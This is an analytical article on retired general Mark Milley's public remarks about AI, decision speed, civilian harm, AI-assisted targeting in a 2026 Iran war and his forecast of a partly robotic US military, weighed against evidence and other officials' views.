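# Mark Milley's talks and interviews on AI and warfare since his retirement

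## Milley's retirement and the 60 Minutes interview on decision speed

Mark Milley is a retired United States Army general who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking post in the American military, from 2019 to 2023. Since retiring, he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots are changing warfare faster than the Pentagon is changing. He made most of that argument in four appearances. CBS aired an interview with him on its news programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023. In May 2024 he shared a panel with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir. That summer he predicted that the US military would become partly robotic, and in August he and Schmidt spoke to the radio network NPR about an essay they had written for *Foreign Affairs*.

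CBS News' *Gen. Mark Milley looks back at war in Afghanistan*, the transcript of the main *60 Minutes* broadcast, describes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president's principal military adviser, as someone who "commands no troops in battle". Milley told the programme that no president has to take the chairman's advice. Before becoming chairman, he ran a large organisation as the Army's chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, and in 2018 he helped set up Army Futures Command to speed up modernisation. His eight years near the top of the Pentagon give authority to his complaints about its slowness, but arguably also make him responsible for some of it.

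Milley's term as chairman ended on 30 September 2023, though Georgetown University (2024) dates his retirement to the day before. Georgetown appointed him a distinguished fellow in residence in February 2024. On the same day, Princeton announced his visiting professorship, which Princeton Alumni Weekly said would run through June 2025. Two days later, JPMorgan Chase hired him to advise its board, senior leaders and clients on dangers around the world, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Hires Retired General Mark Milley as Senior Adviser* (2024).

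Milley also joined the paid speaking circuit, and much of what he says there stays private. The Intercept's *Gen. Mark Milley’s Second Act* (2024) reported on a question-and-answer session for 160 chief executives, organised by the investment bank Moelis & Company, and a speech to university presidents, for which the organiser said no transcript existed. Semafor's *Military generals report for duty on Wall Street* (2024) described Milley addressing private-equity executives at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None of the posts The Intercept lists for Milley is with a weapons maker, whereas James McConville, his successor as Army chief of staff, joined the board of a drone manufacturer.

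In January 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, suspended Milley's security clearance, withdrew his security detail and ordered an inquiry into his conduct, according to CBS News' *Gen. Mark Milley's security detail and security clearance revoked, Pentagon says*. Milley and President Trump had fallen out publicly in the last months of Trump's first term. All four appearances predate the suspension. Milley has kept speaking since, including to Georgetown students in February 2026, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *General Mark Milley Brings Defense Leadership Perspective to McCourt School* (2026).

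### The claim carried over from office

Milley's statements about AI rest on an older claim, that the character of war is changing fundamentally. The fullest version is in a speech he gave on 9 May 2023 in memory of Ash Carter, a former defense secretary. The printed text, *Innovation and National Security* (Milley, 2023), starts from a distinction between the nature and the character of war, which Milley takes from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. The nature of war is violence for political ends, along with the fear, friction and confusion that come with it, and Milley holds that this does not change. The character of war is how armies fight, including where, when, and with which weapons, tactics and organisation. Milley says it changes often, but only occasionally in a fundamental way.

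His model for such a change is the period between the two world wars. Every great power had tanks, aircraft and radio, but Nazi Germany was the first to combine them into an effective way of fighting, and by Milley's account it overran Europe in 18 months. He concludes that owning a technology matters less than combining it with training, doctrine and organisation, and that the United States may not get 18 months to catch up next time.

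Milley then lists what is new. Sensors can now find almost anyone on the Earth's surface, and long-range precision weapons can hit what the sensors find. Robotic vehicles are arriving in the air, at sea and on land. He puts AI last and calls it "perhaps the most powerful of all" because it lets a commander decide sooner than the enemy can. The sensors and weapons make that speed partly a matter of survival. If an enemy can see and hit anything that stays put, a force has to keep moving to survive, and to keep moving it has to keep making quick decisions.

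Milley had made the core of this argument by December 2020, when the news site of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force reserve unit, quoted him saying that better sensing and longer range alone were a fundamental change. He was more cautious about robots then, calling tank units without crews "theoretically conceivable" but adding that he was not saying they would happen. By May 2023, he was telling his audience that they would see at least partly crewless forces within 10 to 15 years.

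Dan Caine, the current chairman, also says that AI and autonomous systems are changing the character of war (Stassis, 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). Two chairmen agreeing shows that the idea is established at the Pentagon, but that is weaker than independent evidence for it. The Carter speech goes further, calling the present shift the largest in recorded history without offering a way to rank it against gunpowder or the atomic bomb. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that ranking.

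### What Milley said about AI on 60 Minutes

The interview aired on 8 October 2023, according to Yidio's episode listing, *60 Minutes Season 56 Episode 4*. CBS filmed part of it at the Pentagon and part aboard the USS Constitution, an eighteenth-century warship in Boston Harbor. Geo News' *TERMINATOR?* (2023), which draws on CBS's coverage, places the AI remarks on the ship. A Navy photograph caption, *General Mark A. Milley Visits USS Constitution* (Minami, 2023), dates the filming there to 28 August. Milley was therefore still chairman when he made the remarks, although they aired after he had retired. It makes sense to read them as the last statement of an official line.

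The main broadcast transcript has no passage on AI, but a partial transcript of the exchange on AI appears on OODA Loop, a consultancy's website named after the idea Milley was explaining. The OODA loop is the cycle that each side in a fight repeats: observe (collect reports), orient (work out what they mean), decide and act.

Milley argues that AI can absorb "massive amounts of complex information very rapidly", far more than a human staff can read, which shortens the time spent observing and orienting. The commander, assisted by software, decides earlier, and the whole cycle takes less time. A side with a shorter cycle acts while its opponent is still responding to a situation that no longer exists. Milley said this gives the faster side a decisive advantage "often times not always".

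To see what the faster side gains, suppose two forces, Blue and Red, face each other, and only Blue has AI to read its reports.

| Step (hypothetical minutes) | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and interpret reports | 5 | 65 |
| Commander decides | 10 | 10 |
| Units carry out the order | 15 | 15 |
| Whole cycle | 30 | 90 |

Both sides start at minute 0. Blue completes moves at minutes 30, 60 and 90, and Red completes its first at minute 90. Red's commander orders that move at minute 75 based on reports, many of which describe positions Blue has since left, so Red's shells land on empty ground. Blue also gets three chances to notice and change a failing plan, while Red gets one.

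Suppose Red has parked wooden decoys in a forest and Blue's software labels them as rocket launchers. Blue fires on them at minute 30. If the next two cycles rely on the same software and images, Blue fires on them twice more, uses up its ammunition and gives away where its guns are. A slower force that sent a scout to look would have done better. The rough break-even point is when Blue's picture is right only one time in three. Blue then makes one sound move in 90 minutes, as many as Red makes if Red is always right, but it also makes two bad moves.

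The argument depends on AI making decisions faster without making them worse. Milley knew this, since his Carter speech attributed the advantage to making "faster decisions more accurately", but his television answer left out accuracy. Whether AI can deliver both is an empirical question, and people close to the subject stress different parts of it. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the chief said the edge will go to the system that has more data "and better understands that data", which emphasizes orienting well. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may become too fast for people to check. Neither claim is a measurement, but both concern the interpretation step, where Blue went wrong.

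Milley had named another limit years earlier. In Brookings' *A conversation with Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, he said that interference with the electromagnetic spectrum is "almost a certainty" in a war with a sophisticated enemy. He said forces must get used to working without perfect command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Blue's five-minute time depends on the reports arriving. If Red jams the radio links, Blue will need about as long as Red's 65 minutes, and possibly longer if its staff has stopped practising the work by hand.

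### Napoleon and Blitzkrieg

Milley gave two historical examples of the value of speed. Napoleon would get up at two in the morning to issue orders, and his marshals would be on the move before the British woke up. Blitzkrieg, the German method of fast armoured attack in the Second World War, applied the same speed to a whole campaign.

The Napoleon story is historically imprecise. Napoleon won his great victories mostly against Austrians, Prussians and Russians, and the one major battle he fought in person against a British commander was Waterloo, which he lost, as Milley concedes in the Carter speech. The German example is sounder, but Germany also lost. Milley says in the same speech that the industrial strength of the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies eventually overcame Germany's head start.

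Both of the fast armies Milley cites lost their wars. This narrows his argument but doesn't refute it, because he claimed in the speech a decisive advantage "especially at the beginning of a war", and Germany had that. Deciding faster can win the opening campaign, but if the opponent survives, factories and allies start to count for more. Milley worries that the next war might not last long enough for them to matter.

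### The forecast, and computers that decide

In remarks quoted by Fox News, Milley also guessed that AI would be "optimized for command and control" within 10 to 15 years at most, which from 2023 means by 2033 to 2038. He did not say what would count as "optimized", so nobody can score the forecast exactly. Adoption, at least, has come early in that period. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven system in the 2026 Iran war. Use in one war does not show that AI is optimized for command and control.

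Milley also said that one could theoretically program computers "to make the decisions themselves", which would be "a whole new world", but he did not recommend it. In June 2023, while still in office, he had told NPR that US policy was to keep humans in the decision-making loop (Michigan Public, 2023).

The speed argument still creates pressure in that direction. In the hypothetical example, the commander's ten minutes of thought take up a ninth of Red's 90-minute cycle but a third of Blue's 30-minute cycle. Once software has cut reading and interpreting down to almost nothing, the human decision is one of the few large delays left, and a force that values speed above all will want to cut that too. Doing so would shorten Blue's cycle to 20 minutes, but it would also remove the person best placed to question whether the launchers are wooden decoys.

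It is also unclear how this fits with Milley's claim that the nature of war stays fixed, since the Carter speech defines war as a decision by humans. The two are compatible if people still choose whether to fight and for what, while software chooses which road a battalion takes, because then only the character of war would change. This distinction is harder to maintain if software can order a strike across a border, because the strike might itself start or widen a war.

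### Whether AI makes war more likely

News coverage mixed Milley's words with other people's. When the interviewer asked whether AI could make war more likely, Milley answered, "It could. It actually could," but did not explain why. He added that leaders were only beginning to come to grips with AI's legal, ethical and moral implications. Geo News cites the International Committee of the Red Cross for the concern that autonomous weapons could cause civilian casualties or escalate a conflict. The headline of its article credits Milley with a warning about military AI "going rogue", but he does not say that in any of the article's quotes.

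One possible explanation follows from Milley's reasoning, though he did not give it. If the faster side can win a decisive advantage at the start, each side in a crisis has a reason to move first and less time to find out what the other intends. Slow, human contact can help, but only if there is time for it before either side acts. Milley described an example in the same interview. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, he called his Chinese counterpart to assure Chinese leaders, who were alarmed by what they saw in Washington, that the United States was not about to attack.

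Milley usually argues, however, that military strength prevents war. In the Carter speech, he said that the purpose of mastering these technologies is to prevent war, since an enemy who knows that American forces can fight this way "will be deterred". Both effects could be real, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the other side believes it can win by striking first. Milley did not address that question in his television answer.

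### How much room AI takes in Milley's general talks

AI was not Milley's usual subject. On 2 April 2024 he gave the Michael Jurist Lecture at Georgetown, a general talk on security, and the account in the student newspaper, The Hoya, does not mention AI. He talked about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and the danger of drawing the military into politics. The article is not a transcript, so he may have mentioned AI in passing. The main *60 Minutes* broadcast also dealt mostly with other subjects, and the AI answer on OODA Loop's page was a reply to a direct question about the technology.

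Milley expressed fear of a war between great powers in both the lecture and his AI remarks. The war for which he wants faster decisions is one with China. He told the Georgetown audience that such a war was neither imminent nor inevitable, that its probability was "not zero", and that it would be devastating.

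## The May 2024 panel on AI, speed and civilian deaths

On 7 May 2024, seven months after the *60 Minutes* interview aired, Milley sat on a panel in Washington with Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp and David Cohen, then deputy director of the CIA. CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin moderated. Israel's war in Gaza was in its eighth month, and much of the conversation was about whether better technology would reduce civilian deaths, which Milley alone among the four panelists doubted.

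The panel was part of the second annual Ash Carter Exchange, a conference in memory of the former defense secretary. Schmidt's think tank on technology and national security, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), organised the conference with Stephanie Carter (SCSP, *Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security Convenes Prominent Public-Sector Leaders*, 2024). SCSP posted its official video of the panel on 10 June (Jack Poulson, *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China*, 2024).

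The speakers had a stake in the answer. Schmidt's think tank hosted the panel, and Karp's company sells targeting software to armies. About 19 minutes in, Karp told the audience that Milley "has scars all over his body" from fighting to get Palantir adopted, and Milley replied, "It's true." A general who spent years pushing for a product has some reason to think well of it. Milley's doubts about technology are more credible than his praise for fast data processing because they ran against that interest.

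### The argument from cities

When asked about the American public's most dangerous misconception, Milley said it was "the idea that war is antiseptic and there's wonder weapons out there", according to Breaking Defense's *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024). He reasoned that people are moving to cities and that war "will occur where the people are". Explosives kill more bystanders where more people live close together, so he expects "very high levels of collateral damage", meaning civilian deaths, injuries and property destruction.

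The population figures support the first step. The United Nations projects 9.7 billion people by 2050, two-thirds of them in cities, compared with roughly half today. The urban population would therefore grow from about 4 billion in 2024 to about 6.5 billion. Gaza already has more than two million people in under 140 square miles, a density similar to London's.

The second step is weaker, because wars aren't always fought where most people live. Cohen pointed out that Ukraine had used its most precise new weapons "mostly out in the field". Even if more wars do move into cities, deaths rise only if crowding grows faster than precision improves, and Milley did not compare the two. If a district is twice as crowded but a new weapon wrecks a quarter of the area the old one did, a strike endangers half as many people.

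Milley acknowledged that weapons can be very precise. He joked that an enemy could use his smartwatch, phone and Fitbit to work out who was sitting in which chair, then kill Cohen without hurting Milley.

Karp said that technology should drastically reduce civilian deaths, and that getting them as low as humanly possible "is a tech problem". He and Milley could both be right, since a great many civilians could still die even after a drastic reduction. But Karp attributes the remaining deaths to inadequate engineering, while Milley thinks they follow from the decision to fight in a city.

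Unlike Karp, who had stated a goal, Cohen offered evidence. He said that autonomous technology in Ukraine could "quite precisely identify targets and hit those targets", and he saw a decent prospect that future wars would not feature mass-casualty events. But he conceded that Ukraine had not used the technology in an urban environment, the setting Milley was discussing. Pentagon data from 2024 also give reason for caution. Air Force Times reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system supplied by Palantir that gathers intelligence and helps choose targets, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, though later versions may do better.

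Schmidt was more guarded than Karp or Cohen. He saw reasons for optimism if the technology was "well executed" and if governments came up with rules. His example was an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets by itself once activated. A person would send it to search a "bounded and precise area" for particular kinds of lawful target, and software would determine when it had found one. Schmidt thought this would work "just fine — until war speeds up". He called the compression of time "the one thing we don't have good answers on".

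### Why faster targeting can undo better targeting

Milley wants that compression, at least for his own side. He told the panel that processing data faster than the enemy is "going to be potentially decisive", repeating his argument about the OODA loop. But the minutes he wants to save include the time someone takes to ask whether a building is a school.

A hypothetical example shows how a gain in accuracy can disappear. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets a day, and 10 are mistakes. Reviewers with half an hour for each target catch 8 of the 10, so the force attacks 92 targets, 2 of them wrongly. Then suppose software halves the rate of mistakes but proposes 1,000 targets a day, 50 of them mistakes. Reviewers with a minute for each target catch only 10 of the 50, so the force attacks 990 targets, 40 of them wrongly. Although the software makes mistakes half as often as the analysts did,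 the share of attacks that are mistaken rises from about 2% to 4%, and their number rises from 2 a day to 40.

The result depends on what commanders do with the time they save. They could propose the same 100 targets and check each one more carefully, which would benefit civilians. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, used to hope for that. At the Council on Foreign Relations meeting *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, held about three months into the 2026 war, he said he was no longer sure, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" had become so intense. He worried about reviewers rubber-stamping targets.

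Gaza was the main real-world example when the panel met. The Israeli military used several AI systems there, including Lavender, which proposed people it classed as suspected militants as targets, Gospel, which proposed buildings, and Where's Daddy, which tracked when suspects went home. A month before the panel, sceptics inside the Israeli military told The Guardian and the magazine +972 that commanders had defined a legitimate target very broadly, accepted high civilian casualties and left people little time to double-check. As a result, they said, AI ended up enabling indiscriminate bombing of civilian homes, Breaking Defense reports.

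Only the last of those choices is about speed. Commanders who tolerate many civilian deaths will cause them even with unlimited time to review. Accuracy about a target's location is also not enough to protect civilians. If Where's Daddy correctly reports that a man has gone home to his family, a strike on him then is likely to kill them too.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that reporting put the error rate of AI-assisted strikes in Gaza at around 10%. The figure does not come from a published audit, and it does not measure how often people made the same mistakes without the software.

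### Milley's defence of Israel's campaign

Milley defended the Israeli campaign by comparing it with American ones. He said he felt horrible for the innocent people dying in Gaza, but that Americans should not get "self-righteous", because the United States had "killed a lot of innocent people" in Mosul and Raqqa, the cities it helped take from Islamic State in 2017. He added that American bombers destroyed 69 Japanese cities in the Second World War, not counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and said "we slaughtered people in massive numbers".

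Poulson called these remarks an explicit justification of war crimes. He cited death tolls of at least 3,200 civilians in the Mosul battle between October 2016 and March 2017, more than 1,600 in Raqqa, and more than 20,000 women and children in Gaza by May 2024. The Gaza figure is over four times the other two combined. Poulson sought comment from two rights organisations at the conference, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, but neither addressed the remarks directly.

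The Japanese example also fits poorly with Milley's own argument. American commanders burned those cities on purpose, so better aim would not have prevented the deaths. The comparison shows that democracies have killed civilians on a huge scale, but not that they had no choice, which matters because the Israeli insiders were complaining about choices.

Milley also scaled the roughly 1,200 Israeli deaths of 7 October 2023 to the American population and got "50 to 100 thousand people dead in a morning". Poulson checked this by dividing 1,200 by Israel's 9.56 million people and multiplying by America's 333 million, which gives about 41,800, so Milley's range is 20% to 140% too high. The correct figure is still appalling, and the error barely weakens his point about how Americans would react. A bigger problem is that the same method also applies to Palestinian deaths. Poulson used it on the 34,844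 deaths then reported in Gaza, a territory of about 2 million people, and got 5.8 million Americans.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested both parts of Milley's position. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days.

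Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven then helps rank targets, identifies the unit best placed to attack each one, and suggests a weapon and a route. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that such tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", a case Milley had been making for years.

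The speed brought early success. Shanahan said Iran's conventional forces were "decimated right off the bat". Nine months later, though, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". As with Blitzkrieg, the early advantage did not decide the war, because the enemy survived.

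Feldstein also estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 70 seconds to decide on each. That assumes decisions are made one at a time, around the clock. Many reviewers can work at once, and officers had vetted some targets long before the war, so the figure illustrates the pressure but does not measure how long anyone spent on a given file.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to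 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, Just Security reports.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was old. They disagree about why nobody corrected it, and how far AI was involved.

| Account | Main cause | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and people familiar with the campaign, March 2026 | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | None in the error; AI might have caught it |
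| Three sources who spoke to CNN, July 2026 | Senior officers ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence | The targeting platform itself carried the alerts |
| Officials involved in the Pentagon's review, September 2026 | Flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts | Overreliance on AI contributed |

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to his sources, the base was a "deliberate" target, one that officers choose and check in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Shanahan also doubted that AI was the root cause, though he said he was relying on instinct and 36 years of experience and did not have many facts about the case.

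The second account is in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said officers passed over the warnings for "expediency". If that is right, this account is the closest to Schmidt's worry on the panel, because the information needed to prevent the strike was in the system and people in a hurry went ahead anyway.

For the third, Micah Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation. The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials Bloomberg cited listed reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

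More than one of these accounts could be true. Analysts could have let the file go out of date years ago, and commanders in 2026 could have trusted a fast system too much to check again. Staff cuts would make both failures more likely, and Michigan Public reports that Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the Pentagon office set up to prevent such strikes.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but had not done so by 26 November 2026. Investigators sent them to Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, in April, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more study. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

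Whatever the findings are, the Minab strike supports part of what Milley told the panel. Accurate missiles killed more than a hundred children because the people who fired them were wrong about what the building was. The strike is weaker evidence for his argument about cities, since there was no street fighting in Minab, although a school on the same block as a naval base is the kind of mixing of civilian and military sites he had in mind.

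One strike out of 13,000 also can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. American forces made them before. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Answering the question would require comparing error rates for people alone, software alone and the two together, which Shanahan says the military must do. Feldstein said that either the error rate for the Iran war was classified or nobody had calculated it.

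Karp's claim is also unresolved, because software that compared the target list with an ordinary online map might have saved the school. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Poulson reports that its staff also presented on the subject at the 2024 conference, but when someone asked how its software for matching weapons to targets accounted for civilian harm, the manager demonstrating the software took it off the screen. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, puts much of the responsibility on the customer. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

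## The 2024 forecast that up to a third of US forces will be robotic

On the May 2024 panel where he doubted that technology would spare civilians, Milley also predicted that within 10 to 15 years "about a third of the U.S. military is ...", including ships, pilotless aircraft and crewless tanks, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA* (2024). He returned to the forecast at two public events that summer.

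The first was a Washington Post Live event on 13 June. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that Milley expected "sophisticated militaries", such as those of the United States, Russia and China, to "become robotic" over the next 10 to 15 years. He said the world was close to having a pilotless air force, a sailorless navy and a crewless tank, but the change "won't be 100 percent" and people would still serve.

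The second was a conference that the news outlet Axios held on 11 July to launch a defense newsletter. Milley guessed there that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years, according to Ceder's *One-Third of the Military Could Be Robotic by 2039*. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* reports that he added that the number of human troops "will probably be reduced".

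There is little reason to think that GE Aerospace, which sponsored the July event, shaped Milley's figure, because he had already given it in May on a stage GE did not sponsor. GE does gain from talk of rapid change, since it sells engines for new aircraft. One of its vice presidents used a sponsored segment at the July event to say that defense technology was at "an inflection point", citing the company's new heat-resistant engine parts, according to Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst “the most fundamental change”*.

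### How the forecast hardened

Milley was much less sure in December 2020, when he treated crewless units as only a theoretical possibility and told Brookings that he was "not really sure" when the new technologies would arrive. In March 2023 he appeared on an episode of *None of the Above*, a podcast from the Eurasia Group Foundation (2023), that was mainly about how the war in Ukraine might end. He also predicted that much of the world's armies, navies and air forces would be robotic within 15 years, according to a Business Insider article excerpted by WNU Editor in *Top US General Predicts Much Of The World's Militaries 'Will Be Robotic'*.

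| Date | What Milley expected | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Significant combined use of robotics, AI and other new technologies; wholly crewless units only a possibility | Mid-2030s to about 2050 |
| March 2023 | Much of the world's forces robotic | By 2038, perhaps sooner |
| May 2024 | About a third of the US military robotic | 2034 to 2039 |
| June 2024 | US, Russian and Chinese forces robotic, though not wholly | 2034 to 2039 |
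| July 2024 | 25% to a third of the US military robotic | 2034 to 2039 |

The earliest date hardly moved in those four years, but Milley dropped the later dates and began to treat the outcome as expected rather than possible. The war in Ukraine probably influenced this change a lot. In June 2023 he told NPR that Ukraine was showing "snippets" of the new character of war, including the widespread use of drones, and a year later he supported his forecast by saying, "You already see that with drone warfare."

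The war in Ukraine is a good reason to expect more robots, but it doesn't show that they will make up a third of US forces. Milley called that figure a guess, and the reports of the three 2024 events give no calculation behind it. He also widened it slightly between May and July, from "about a third" to a range that starts at 25%.

### A third of what?

Milley did not say whether he meant a third of the vehicles, the budget, the fighting or the force as a whole, and these shares could differ widely. If an armoured force bought 100 robots to work alongside 200 crewed vehicles, a third of its vehicles would be robotic. But if the robots mostly carried supplies forward and brought the wounded back, they would probably do much less than a third of the fighting.

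| Measure (hypothetical) | Crewed vehicles | Robots | Robots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Purchase cost | $2 billion ($10 million each) | $50 million ($500,000 each) | 2.4% |
| Combat tasks a month | 900 | 100 | 10% |

This force fully meets Milley's forecast by the first measure but is still overwhelmingly crewed by the other two. The count is also easy to inflate. Buying 300 small drones at $2,000 each, or $600,000 in total, would raise the force's robotic share to two-thirds.

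A third could also mean a third of the combined number of robots and people. General Caine, the current chairman, puts the American force at 2.8 million members. If all of them stayed, the military would need 1.4 million robots. If robots replaced people one for one, it would need about 930,000 robots and would have that many fewer people. Milley's remark about fewer troops suggests some replacement, but he did not say how much.

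What counts as robotic is also unclear. The MQ-9 Reaper drone has been in service since 2007 and has no one aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it. If Reapers count, the United States had already been using robotic aircraft for 17 years when Milley spoke. Axios' summary describes the future share as "robotic and driven by AI systems", which would exclude a Reaper flown by hand.

A practical way to test the forecast is to measure the share of aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles in active units that operate with nobody aboard, leaving out drones small enough for a soldier to carry and anything built to be used once. These categories follow Milley's own list of ships, aircraft and tanks. The share of combat tasks done by robots would fit his argument better, since the character of war is about how armies fight, but armed forces don't publish that figure and would struggle to agree on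 what counts as one task. Someone could count each category separately in 2034 and 2039, with 25% as the pass mark. Publishing the robots' share of purchase cost as well would show whether they were doing the work of the expensive machines or only adding to the count. "Up to a third", the phrase in Axios' coverage, wouldn't work as a pass mark because 2% would satisfy it.

### Where US forces stand in 2026

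Two years after the forecast, Pentagon leaders talk much as Milley did. In April 2026 Caine said that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). He also assumed that most of his university audience used AI language models daily, and complained that Pentagon staff did not yet do so.

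By September, Caine was describing autonomous weapons as a present danger, telling an Air Force conference that American commanders must assume such systems will hunt their formations (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He cited Ukraine, where some small drones now use computer vision to keep flying at a target after jamming has cut their links. He said a new Russian recruit's life expectancy at certain points on the front was as little as 20 to 30 minutes.

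Caine's American example was a rescue. In June 2026 an uncrewed boat called the Corsair, operated by the Navy's Task Force 59, found and picked up two Army helicopter pilots who had gone down near Oman during the conflict with Iran. Caine said the operation depended on several years of testing. But one boat's rescue is little evidence of how much of the fleet is robotic. Caine did not give a target share of his own. He asked for a "high-low mix" of capabilities, which leaves plenty of room for expensive crewed ships and aircraft.

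The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy robots in bulk was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within 24 months to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Even complete success would have fallen far short of Milley's forecast by headcount. If "multiple thousands" meant 5,000, there would be one vehicle for every 560 members of the force.

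Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025, but its work is unfinished. More than a year later, Pentagon staff still faced "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" in buying and deploying affordable drones (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has responded by reorganising. In July 2026 he put offensive and defensive uncrewed systems under a single portfolio manager who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). In September the Navy opened a centre in Virginia to work out how to use these systems in combat (Harper (2026), in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*).

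The largest change still to come is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own people and equipment. The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation from Congress first. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, and Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that the team's leaders had issued near-term deadlines, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth is also creating job specialties so that troops can make a career in autonomous warfare.

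Those careers could matter more than the next order of drones. Researchers speaking at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argued that a military service's identity is the main reason it buys one technology over another, and that the services mostly build their identities around crewed machines. On this view, an air force run by pilots will keep favoring crewed aircraft. This is a serious objection to Milley's forecast, which seems to assume that forces adopt what works. Officers in a command that promoted them for their work with robots would have a reason to argue for buying more, but the command would have to win money from services that don't want to lose it.

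Manufacturing could be another limit. At the July 2024 Axios event, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, called scaling it up the country's weakest area as warfare changes. As of late 2026, Milley looks right that US forces are becoming more robotic, and the Pentagon is building the organisation that he has long said matters more than owning the technology. But nothing in these announcements shows that it is on course for a force that is 25% robotic.

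### What Milley thinks about human control

A force with many more robots has to decide how much they may do without human approval. In June 2023, while still in office, Milley told NPR that US policy was to keep humans in the decision-making loop, and that this was "not the policy necessarily of adversarial countries". He also raised the possibility of international agreements to limit military AI, as earlier treaties had limited other powerful weapons.

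In July 2024, Milley told Axios, "I lean toward humans in the loop," but said people would have to "come to grips with" the question over the next decade or so. According to Ceder, part of his reasoning was that humans have an ethical framework for making decisions and technology has no morality. Milley then said one could imagine an AI-enabled robot making its own decisions, and asked, "Is that something the world wants?"

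That is a mild position for someone predicting that robots will make up as much as a third of the force by the 2030s, because he leaves the hard question open for the years when the robots are due to arrive. The number of robots alone will make it hard to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack before it happens. Bajak reported in 2023 that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into a supervisory role, especially if armies use drone swarms.

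Jamming is an even more direct problem, because a person can approve an attack only while the drone's communication link works. When the link is lost, the drone must either give up the attack or carry on by itself, and the drones Caine described in Ukraine carry on. A commander who expects heavy jamming will find drones that can do this much more useful.

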